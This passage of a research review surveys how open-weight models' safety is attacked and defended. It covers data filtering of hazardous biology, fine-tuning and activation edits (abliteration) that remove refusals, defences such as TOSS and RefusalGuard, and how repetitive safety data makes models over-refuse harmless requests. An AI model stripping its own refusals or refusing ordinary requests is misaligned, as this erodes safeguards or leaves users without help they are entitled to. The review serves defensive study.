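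The researchers also attacked the models' activations, searching for changes that would make a model answer test questions correctly without altering its weights. This differs from abliteration, but it is a useful check on whether the filtered models still contained knowledge that a better-chosen edit could release. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but it failed against the filtered models when the researchers scored the answers separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it led the models to exploit clues in the answer options. If so, the attack released little knowledge because the filtered models contained little.

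### Supplied text and false documents

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much filtered models gain from text supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but came close to the unfiltered model's score when the prompt included the relevant one.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this, and often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer. The two methods complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's use of knowledge from elsewhere. The combination also did better than filtering alone against prompts containing worked examples and against the attack on activations.

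None of the combinations withstood fine-tuning followed by supplied text. This fits the earlier results, because fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking and the supplied text then makes up for what the filter removed. The attack is realistic for an open-weight model, since one person can do both steps. However, the test used a single passage that already contained the answer. It did not cover tasks that require combining facts from many sources or drawing on practical experience that is hard to find in writing. Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt might be much harder for those tasks.

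The researchers also tried teaching the models false information, rather than only keeping them ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the expert-labelled papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one altered so heavily that it was partly nonsense. They mixed these documents into the last phase of training. Multiple-choice tests showed that the models learned the true material slightly more slowly when attacked. On the other tests, the false documents were more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

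O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since a model cannot learn correct facts from incorrect ones. They suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them use clues in the questions. The rewriting model also altered each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. The failure may therefore come from how they made the documents, and a more coherent set might work better.

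### The cost of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They defend filtering by arguing that an attacker would struggle to obtain good data. They point out that the creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and suggest that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

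That figure overstates the cost of this attack. It includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and material on subjects other than biology. The papers were already published, so much of the expense lay in choosing and labelling them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that truly hazardous material might be much harder to collect, because it would take rarer expertise. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well the attack works, and the data-cost argument depends on that relationship.

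The cost of computing is easier to estimate. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. They describe the lost performance as recoverable within the 10,000 steps, which seems to conflict with the finding that the filtered models stayed below the baseline. The two accounts may use different baselines. The unfiltered model also improved with fine-tuning, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's original score and still trail the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning.

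Maiwald and colleagues then studied protein language models, whose training data are easy to get. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models learn from sequences of words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some have excluded viral data from training as a precaution. To test this precaution, the researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

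Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left other predictions almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version improved considerably at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while the filtered version improved only about a third as much. For other proteins, the two versions improved equally.

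Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the most expensive case required less than $80 of computing. The restored model also responded to later training almost exactly as the unfiltered one did, so the recovery was not superficial. These results come from one family of models, with a single training run for each setting, and they measure prediction, which falls far short of the ability to cause harm.

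In earlier work on released biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that fine-tuning, or extracting information directly from a model's activations, may recover abilities that developers had tried to prevent by excluding data. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which fine-tuning improved some of the excluded abilities of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. That study had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it could not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored. Training matched pairs of models from scratch made that comparison possible.

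For protein models, the difficulty of obtaining data offers almost no protection, since most of the relevant sequences are public. This does not refute O'Brien and colleagues' argument, which depends on the data being scarce. One result supports their argument, because the protein models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well and did not readily generalise from other families. Restricting access to the data could therefore work where filtering alone does not. For language models, the strength of a filter depends on how hard it is to find text on the filtered subject, which varies by subject.

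### Filtering parts of documents

The *Deep Ignorance* filter keeps or removes whole documents. If a long, harmless article contains two relevant sentences, the filter must either discard the article or leave the sentences in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects such as biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

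Rathi and Radford tried two versions of filtering medical tokens during pretraining. In the first, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. To find the tokens, they first labelled a sample using a tool that breaks a model's activations down into interpretable features, such as one for references to health. They then trained a small classifier on that sample to label the full training text.

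Token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and their written answers to health questions were 10 to 20 times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were nonsense, and others were fluent but wrong.

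Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for filtering documents and more than 7,000-fold for removing tokens. The larger figure warrants caution. It exceeds the range of computation their experiments covered, so it seems to rely on extending a trend below the smallest model they trained.

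The slowdown increased with model size, which matters because the models people download are often much larger than those in these experiments. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in proteins, and they cite a 2026 study that reports it for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. This is probably because larger models learn more from the text that the filter removes, so they lose more without it. None of this work covers models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

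Document filtering did less well when the models were attacked. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until those models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same to a model treated with a leading unlearning method, which randomises the model's activations on the target subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

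O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet they found more than a tenfold advantage over methods applied after pretraining. The two studies differed in subject, model size and comparison methods. One measured success by answers to questions, the other by how well the model predicted text. A model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical writing before it learns many facts, so the prediction measure may show recovery sooner. Even so, the advantage of document filtering is less certain than it would appear from *Deep Ignorance* alone.

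### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach lets a model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parameters that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this during pretraining. The developer divides the weights into a general part and a removable part. Training on dangerous text changes only the removable part. When the model trains on other text, the developer sets the removable part to zero, so the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the removable part to zero permanently.

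*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method assigns some experts to hazardous knowledge. Dangerous text updates only those experts, and ordinary text updates only the others. For ordinary text, the method sets the hazardous experts' scores to minus infinity so the router can't choose them. The router learns from both kinds of text, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

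The main attraction is that a single training run can produce two models, whereas filtering would require training a second one. A company could offer the complete model to trusted users and release the reduced one openly. It must delete the removable part before the open release, however, because anyone who downloads that part can use it.

The two methods face different risks. If confinement during pretraining works, the general part of the model never learns the dangerous material directly. The mixture-of-experts method moves knowledge that the model already has, so it relies on the original experts losing that knowledge as training continues. Parts of the model that stay fixed may also keep some of what they learned. Fine-tuning has repeatedly restored knowledge that unlearning seemed to erase, so the important test for this method is whether fine-tuning can do so after the hazardous experts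 are removed.

### The knowledge and willingness hypothesis

The results on knowledge seem to conflict with the studies of harmful and toxic text, in which filtering alone sometimes made models less safe or harder to steer. Those studies suggested that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies only to tendencies, such as producing toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts come from relatively few documents, so removing those documents should leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge without making it less willing to comply.

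*Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's work on medicine provide evidence for the first half. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters. For the second half, they rely mainly on *Safety Pretraining*, the toxic-text study and their own re-test, in which filtering gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning.

This evidence is indirect. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, whereas the models in the re-test had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. The attacks used different data, and the researchers scored the results differently. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. The question can't be answered from the *Deep Ignorance* models alone, because they weren't trained to refuse requests.

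Rathi and Radford come closer to testing both in the same models. After filtering, they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

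Filtering for knowledge can therefore affect how easily a model learns to refuse, and the effect can go either way. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with tokens removed learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. That is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling two branches of medicine apart, so a developer might find it difficult to make a model discuss one part of a filtered subject and refuse another. Refusal was easier to teach, but Rathi and Radford did not attack the refusals after training them, so their result does not show whether refusal was also harder to remove.

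Evidence against the hypothesis would include a filtered model regaining precise knowledge without access to the excluded material. O'Brien and colleagues saw no sign of this after training on encyclopaedia text. The protein models did recover some of their lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins after fine-tuning on measurements from other proteins, but they still performed worse than unfiltered models with the same training. Facts about one subject can depend on principles that also appear in others, and a filter that preserves ordinary science has to leave those principles in. Similarly, in the experiment with invented drugs, models could work out harmful answers by reversing the warnings that remained.

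Filtering has so far been more effective on larger models, but more capable models might still be better at this kind of inference. These studies mostly measured recall and prediction, and they did not include models trained to reason at length. Such a model might reconstruct a missing fact that a simpler one could only have memorised.

The hypothesis would also be weakened if filtering changed a tendency lastingly. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about AI reduced the share of misaligned choices, so a filter can change a tendency, at least before further training. But this change would contradict the hypothesis only if it survived as much hostile fine-tuning as the gaps in biological knowledge did.

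A direct test would compare three models of the same size with the same post-training. Researchers would remove a scientific subject from the first model's pretraining data, remove examples of harmful compliance from the second's, and leave the third's unfiltered. They would then attack all three in the same way and measure how often each model tried to comply and how often its answers were correct. If the hypothesis is right, the first model should comply as readily as the third but get more of the science wrong, and the second should soon match the third on both measures.

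## Fine-tuning experiments with harmless data

Researchers already knew that harmless training can weaken refusals, so the pretraining studies used school mathematics to test whether refusals last. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this weakening in October 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the company kept on its own servers but let customers train further.

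"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) reports that Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo both became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers used ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, including Alpaca and Dolly, which developers commonly use to teach models to follow instructions. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The loss of safety was smaller than after fine-tuning on small sets of harmful examples, which removed most of both models' refusals.

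Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the loss of safety. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since training only on helpful answers rewards the model for answering and never for declining. They worried that developers might not notice the change. Someone might turn a model into a tutor for high school students, trust its original safety training, and release it without realizing that it now answers harmful requests.

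Later studies found the same effect in newer models and with narrower data, including the GSM8K school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that as training continued, models got better at their task but also complied with harmful requests more often. Compliance rose less with mathematics and code data than with harmful data, which raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.5% to nearly 100%. Four protective methods delayed the rise during training on harmful data, but none stopped it.

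### Repeated runs and the severity of answers

Most of these experiments ran each fine-tuning setup only once. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much results vary across repeated runs of the same setup. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (one billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-v0.3 (seven billion) on 14,624 questions and answers from either Dolly or Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions. Each run made five passes, or epochs, through the data. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the examples.

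Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with between 73% and 82% of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, a difference of about 40 requests that depended only on the seed. A researcher who ran each setup once could easily mistake a gap that large for the benefit of a protective method.

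The same model also gave different answers across repeated tests, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. When asked for insults about Asian students, one Llama model criticised the user in one run and made racist remarks in another.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but gives the names of versions released without instruction training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase came from the models learning to answer requests of any kind, and the results are weaker evidence of how easily a model loses learned refusals.

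Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model runs, which a downloaded model would lack.

A count of refusals also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. For the hate speech requests, the researchers scored the answers with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both the Llama and Mistral models as complying with a request for insults to use against a relative at a family dinner. The Llama model replied with a remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, while the Mistral model produced a list of insults that scored 0.90.

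After training on Dolly, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average, and its worst answers became much more toxic. The Llama model complied more often as training continued, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

Toxicity is a suitable measure only for hate speech. For a request to write attack software, the question is whether the code works.

### Why harmless datasets differ

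Developers fine-tuning a model would want to remove examples that weaken its safety before training. Filtering for harmful content is not enough because these examples contain none, so researchers have proposed several other properties to look for.

He, Xia and Henderson found in 2024 that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones in the way a model processes them, and that fine-tuning on these weakens safety more than fine-tuning on other harmless examples. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary of that study, lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. This may help explain why school mathematics, which has no obvious connection with crime or weapons, weakens refusal in so many experiments.

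Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, found that harmless examples very different from what an aligned model normally produces can do disproportionate damage to safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless data can also weaken safety when training on them rewards answering where the model used to refuse.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reviews research on a different kind of similarity, between the new data and the data from the model's original safety training. This similarity can be hard to check because few developers publish their safety training data. The 2026 paper instead proposes scoring each example by how far it moves the model's weights in directions associated with unsafe behaviour. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

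Even if the score is accurate, removing whole examples can eliminate much of the benefit of fine-tuning. A developer building a mathematics tutor can't discard every example in a mathematical format, and an unusual example may teach the model something new.

### Selecting tokens instead of examples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tried to avoid this drawback by removing parts of examples. To find where fine-tuning had reduced safety, they compared a fine-tuned model's token probabilities with those of the original model and of a deliberately unsafe one. The biggest shifts towards the unsafe model came in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Ignoring the first five tokens of every training answer improved safety but made the model worse at its task. Some later tokens also showed large shifts, so position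 alone was a poor guide to which tokens to remove.

Their method, TOSS, begins by training two reference models from the same original. One learns from harmful answers and the other from good examples of the intended task. TOSS then gives each token y in the new training answers a score:

S(y) = log P(y) under the unsafe model − log P(y) under the task model.

P(y) is the probability a model assigns to token y, given the text before it. If the unsafe model gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the task model gives it 0.05, the score is ln(0.50/0.05), or about 2.3. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −2.3. A high score means the token is typical of harmful answers and unhelpful for the task.

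TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and ignores the top 10% during fine-tuning, much as one of Rathi and Radford's filters did with medical tokens in pretraining. Ranking tokens within each answer was less safe, because harmful answers contain far more unsafe tokens than harmless ones. A second version, TOSS-Pro, trains the unsafe model further on the examples containing the highest-scoring tokens, then scores all the tokens again.

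The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data and chose the better answer, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. An additional experiment used data with no explicitly harmful examples. The table also includes SEAL, an earlier method that discards whole examples.

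| Win rate | Mixed data: SEAL | Mixed data: TOSS | Harmless data: SEAL | Harmless data: TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 68.8% | 87.5% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Harmful requests (Anthropic HH) | 58.2% | 88.8% | 51.8% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary tasks | 57.4% | 68.4% | 52.4% | 60.6% |

TOSS did very well when the training data contained harmful examples. With harmless data, it improved safety much less and only matched SEAL on HEx-PHI, though its advantage was clearer on ordinary tasks. The harmless data were not typical, because the researchers had added examples already known to weaken safety, including 400 from a collection that Qi and colleagues had classed as implicitly harmful. TOSS might help less with an ordinary dataset.

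The win rates also don't measure how often the models complied. A model can win a comparison by giving a slightly less harmful answer, so an 88% win rate doesn't correspond to any particular ASR.

TOSS requires its user to collect harmful data and train an unsafe model, and the result depends on how well that model represents harmful answers. With the weakest of three reference models, the HEx-PHI win rate for Llama 2 fell from about 70% to 44%, worse than with no selection. TOSS-Pro reached about 74% starting from any of the three, so its extra rounds are worth running when harmful data are scarce. Developers can also reuse a selection for other models, since one made with the 8-billion-parameter model improved safety in two smaller Llama models that divide text into the same tokens.

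### Adding safety examples

A simpler precaution is to mix examples of refusal into the fine-tuning data. Li, Liu and colleagues included this method in their main comparison, where it gave little or no benefit beyond that of deleting tokens at random. On HEx-PHI, the Llama 3 model trained with added safety examples had a win rate of 64.6%, compared with 65.0% for the one trained after random deletion. For Llama 2, the figures were 51.3% and 49.2%. However, the data contained only a few safety examples and 22,000 harmful ones, and the method might work better with harmless data.

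*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical case for using substitute safety data to limit the loss of safety during fine-tuning, since people who fine-tune a model rarely have its original safety data. It finds that the trade-off between safety and ability depends on how similar the datasets are and how much their contexts overlap. Safety examples chosen without regard to the task may therefore give disappointing results.

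A model trained on safety examples can also stay safe on average but fail on particular requests. The usual method trains the model to reduce the sum of its error on the task and its error on the safety examples. Suppose a model starts with an error of 0.2 on each of 100 safety examples, where a higher error means the correct refusal is less probable. After fine-tuning, the error is 0.1 on 95 examples and 2.1 on the other five. The average is still 0.2, but the model may now answer five requests it used to refuse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse, which would count those five examples directly.

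The wording of the refusals may matter as much as their number. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety through later fine-tuning, and attributes much of the problem to formulaic refusals. A model trained to give the same short apology to many different harmful requests can learn the phrase quickly without connecting it to what makes each request harmful. Later training on harmless data then easily displaces the phrase.

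### Too much refusal from safety data

Repetitive refusals in training data can also cause over-refusal. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers in three safety datasets with those in ordinary instruction data. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 20.5% for the ordinary answers and 4.8%, 10.3% and 15.2% for the three safety datasets. The paper presents the lowest figure as typical of safety data, but the average of the three is about 10%.

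Another measure was entropy, which is low when a text keeps using the same words. The most repetitive safety dataset had an entropy of 9.18, compared with 12.05 for the ordinary answers. If these figures are in bits, they correspond to choosing at random from about 580 and 4,200 equally common words, respectively. The requests in safety data are varied, but the answers are often close to "I'm sorry, but". Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on such data learns to apologise at superficial signs of danger. In one of their examples, a student asks how to "smash" an exam and the model refuses to answer.

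Researchers trained one-billion-parameter Llama models on data with different shares of safety examples. They then measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 63% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 81% | 97% |

The first 10% of safety data raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 11 points, the largest increase for the amount added. The rate fell slightly between 50% and 70%, so more safety data did not always mean more refusals. The most puzzling result is that the model trained without the added safety data still refused 63% of harmless requests, which that data can't explain. Each safety example replaced an ordinary one, so some of the increase could come from the loss of ordinary training.

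Relatedly, Liu and colleagues found that as the share of safety data grew, the models' activations varied more and more along a few directions, as if the models were sorting requests by fewer features. They report that penalizing this during training reduced false refusals by more than 35 points while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe requests. The result suggests that a developer can reduce over-refusal without removing safety examples.

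This complicates the advice to add safety data before adapting a model. Repetitive refusals in that data may make the model decline harmless requests and still fail to protect it during the next round of fine-tuning. Varied refusals specific to each request should help with both problems, although neither study tested both effects in the same models.

### The dispute over training settings

Some researchers attribute much of the damage to how people fine-tune, regardless of the data they use. The main setting in dispute is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If a lower rate could prevent the damage, developers would not need to screen the data.

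*DataRx* (2026) measured how attack success rate (ASR) changed after fine-tuning on specific tasks at two learning rates, and found that the change depended on the rate. This may explain why some earlier studies saw little danger in task-specific training. They tended to use conservative rates and models with strong initial safety, so they may have underestimated the risk for other models. Even at the lower rate, a Mistral model with the weakest safety training of those tested became substantially less safe. The higher rate also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so developers have a reason to use it.

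Fraser and colleagues have the best evidence that the data matter when the settings stay the same. They had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers using the same training procedure. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers even made it slightly safer. This suggests that the fine-tuning process itself did not cause most of the damage.

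These models were trained at the learning rate that *DataRx* treats as conservative, so they became more harmful without an aggressive setting. Still, the experiment does not completely separate the effect of the data from that of the settings. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes the weights very little. Training on other people's answers changes the weights more, as does raising the learning rate. The test shows that new content is necessary for most of the damage, but not which features of that content are responsible.

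The two explanations are compatible if the settings mainly determine how far fine-tuning moves a model and the data mainly determine the direction. A short move would then do little damage in any direction, and a long move would do little if it avoided whatever produces refusal. Researchers can test the claim about long moves by letting a model learn a task while discouraging movement in particular directions.

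### RefusalGuard

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) built a fine-tuning method on this principle. They start from research suggesting that refusal uses several related directions in a model's activations, rather than the single direction Arditi and colleagues described. Before fine-tuning, they find these directions at several layers of the original model and keep them fixed as a reference.

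RefusalGuard leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It learns small adjustments to the activations, which the model applies as it runs. If h is an activation before the adjustment and h′ is the activation after it, the adjustment is h′ − h. RefusalGuard splits this into a part that lies along the refusal directions and a part at right angles to them, and it penalises only the first part. Training minimises

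total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖².

P keeps only the part of an adjustment that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an adjustment has a length of 3 along the refusal directions and 4 at right angles to them, the penalty counts only the 3, giving 3² = 9. The model can therefore keep learning the task as long as it doesn't disturb refusal.

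Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model processes a batch of task examples with the current adjustments.
2. The method calculates the error on the task.
3. It measures how much of each adjustment lies along the refusal directions, and adds the penalty.
4. It updates the adjustments to reduce the total.

Most of the paper's experiments use a small set of harmful examples, but some use harmless data. The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The comparison method is LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and JailbreakBench are sets of harmful requests.

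| | Gemma-2-2B: LoRA | Gemma-2-2B: RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B: LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AdvBench | 42.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 3.5% |
| ASR, DirectHarm4 | 39.0% | 7.0% | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| ASR, JailbreakBench | 46.0% | 6.0% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| AdvBench answers with the highest harm ratings | 48.0% | 28.0% | 42.0% | 24.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 78.0% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 79.3% |

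After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics, the Llama model complied with more than a third of harmful requests, about half the rate after LoRA training on harmful examples (69% to 75%). With RefusalGuard, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5% or less, and mathematics accuracy was lower than with LoRA by 1.7 points for Llama and 3.7 points for Gemma. Llama's results were similar after training on medical questions and on general instructions, with ASRs of 33% to 40% for LoRA and 4% to 5.5% for RefusalGuard.

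The harm ratings are much less favourable. For Gemma on AdvBench, 95% of RefusalGuard's answers counted as refusals, yet 28% received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harm. At least 23% must therefore have counted as both refusals and seriously harmful. This could happen if some replies open with a refusal and then provide the harmful material, or if the judge is unreliable. By the harm ratings, RefusalGuard reduced seriously harmful answers from 48% to 28%, a much smaller improvement than the fall in ASR suggests.

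The mathematics scores are also odd, because Asif and Amiri describe exact match as stricter than accuracy but report higher exact-match than accuracy scores on GSM8K. The tables also give no range across repeated runs. Chance variation as large as Fraser and colleagues found could not produce an ASR gap of more than 30 points, but it could affect comparisons between methods scoring within a few points of each other.

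LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard adjusts activations, so the penalty is not the only difference between them. A further experiment with the Llama model varies only the penalty's strength, λ. Without the penalty, the ASR was 41% and the task score was 78.1%. With λ at 0.1, they were 12% and 77.2%, and with λ at 0.5, they were 7% and 74.9%. The moderate penalty of 0.1 removed most of the increase in compliance and lowered the task score by only 0.9 points, which is good evidence that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

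Measurements of the activations support the same explanation. Over 1,000 steps without the penalty, the share of each change that lay along the refusal directions rose from 0.12 to 0.46, while the ASR rose from 7% to 41%. With RefusalGuard, the share reached only 0.20 and the ASR reached only 12%.

RefusalGuard and TOSS are for people who want their adapted model to keep refusing harmful requests. A developer who downloads an open-weight model can use either method without help from the company that trained it, but has to know about the risk and accept some extra work. Someone who wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune without using these methods. Neither method is designed to withstand activation edits, which other kinds of fine-tuning are meant to resist.

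## Tests of activation edits on models trained with different data

An activation edit involves no training, so a model that keeps refusing after fine-tuning may still stop refusing after an edit. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether pretraining data affects how well refusals survive such an edit. They counted refusals before and after the same kind of edit in six of the 1.7-billion-parameter *Safety Pretraining* models, which differ mainly in their pretraining text. They also tested four ordinary open-weight models.

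### Ten models before and after one edit

Each model answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, first without the edit and then with it applied while the model ran. GPT-5 classified all 2,000 answers as refusals or non-refusals.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests after the edit |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | Fell |
| Safest text only | Fell |
| Safest text and rewritten text | Fell a long way from the highest starting level of the six |
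| The same, with harmfulness tags | Changed little |
| The same, with refusal dialogues and no tags | Fell less than without the dialogues |
| The same, with both dialogues and tags | Changed least of the six |
| SmolLM2 (1.7B, ordinary training) | Fell sharply |
| GLM-4 (9B) | Fell |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Fell more than GLM-4 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | Did not fall |

The models rarely refused harmless requests, before or after the edit, so those that held up were not simply refusing everything.

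Neither removing harmful text from the pretraining data nor rewriting it protected refusals from the edit. Removing it had also failed to protect them from fine-tuning on school mathematics. The models kept more of their refusals when their pretraining text also contained tags or refusal dialogues. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that a mixture of safety texts spreads the signals behind refusal across more of a model's activations, so that removing one direction leaves others in place. They offer this as an explanation of the refusal counts and did not measure how widely the signals were spread.

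The result for the tags is surprising because Li, Tang and colleagues judged them much less effective without SafeBeam. Agnihotri and colleagues do not mention using SafeBeam, so the tags seem to have helped under ordinary decoding. Learning to predict the tags may give a model an extra internal cue that a text is harmful, even when the decoding method does not use them.

### Checking the conclusions

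Fifty harmful requests are enough to detect a large change but not to rank similar models. If a model refuses about half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. At a refusal rate of 90%, it is about 8 points. Testing whether one model's refusals fell less than another's involves four rates, one before and one after the edit for each model, so the margin can reach about 28 points. Using the same requests for every model probably reduces it somewhat. The difference between ordinary SmolLM2 and the model trained with every kind of safety text may well be real, but the order of the models that held up best could be due to chance.

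The paper gives no error bars because, according to its checklist, they were too expensive. Judging all 2,000 answers cost about $5, although running the models costs more. Each mixture of text also had only one trained model, so the results don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

Judging by the names of the released files, the model trained on every kind of safety text seems to have gone through a later version of instruction tuning than the other five. Its strong result could therefore come partly from better post-training. The comparison between rewritten text with and without tags does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that pretraining text matters.

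Agnihotri and colleagues also conclude that "refusal-only" training is easy to neutralise, but they did not test the effect of refusal training in isolation. The model trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and it held up better than the model without the dialogues. The closest match to refusal-only training is the model pretrained on raw web text, which learned to refuse from examples in instruction tuning, and it did lose refusals. The results therefore support the narrower claim that refusals taught only after pretraining are fragile. They also suggest that adding refusals to pretraining helps.

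The study measured willingness to answer rather than harm. Any attempt to answer, even a partial one, counted as a non-refusal, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model may know too little to give a useful answer to many harmful requests. To check GPT-5's judgments, two people labelled each system's answers to ten of the requests, and they agreed on 195 of 200. The correlation with their refusal counts was 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for matching stock phrases. The models were poor judges of their own answers. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that GPT-5 did not.

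The result for Qwen3 suggests that a model may have kept refusing because the edit missed the direction that controls refusal. The study estimated the refusal direction differently from most others, which use the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests.

### The same models under stronger edits

There is good evidence that this happened with Qwen3. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested Qwen3-14B, and every edit they tried made it substantially harmful. They mainly set out to compare defences against abliteration, but they also attacked eight models with no added defence. Four of their five attacks wrote activation edits into the weights, and the fifth forced the model to begin its answer by agreeing to help. A classifier scored how harmful the answers to harmful questions were, from 0 to 1.

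The table shows the undefended models' harm scores after the standard edit, which removes the average difference, and after the most effective of the four edits, which adapts to each model.

| Model | Standard edit | Most effective edit |
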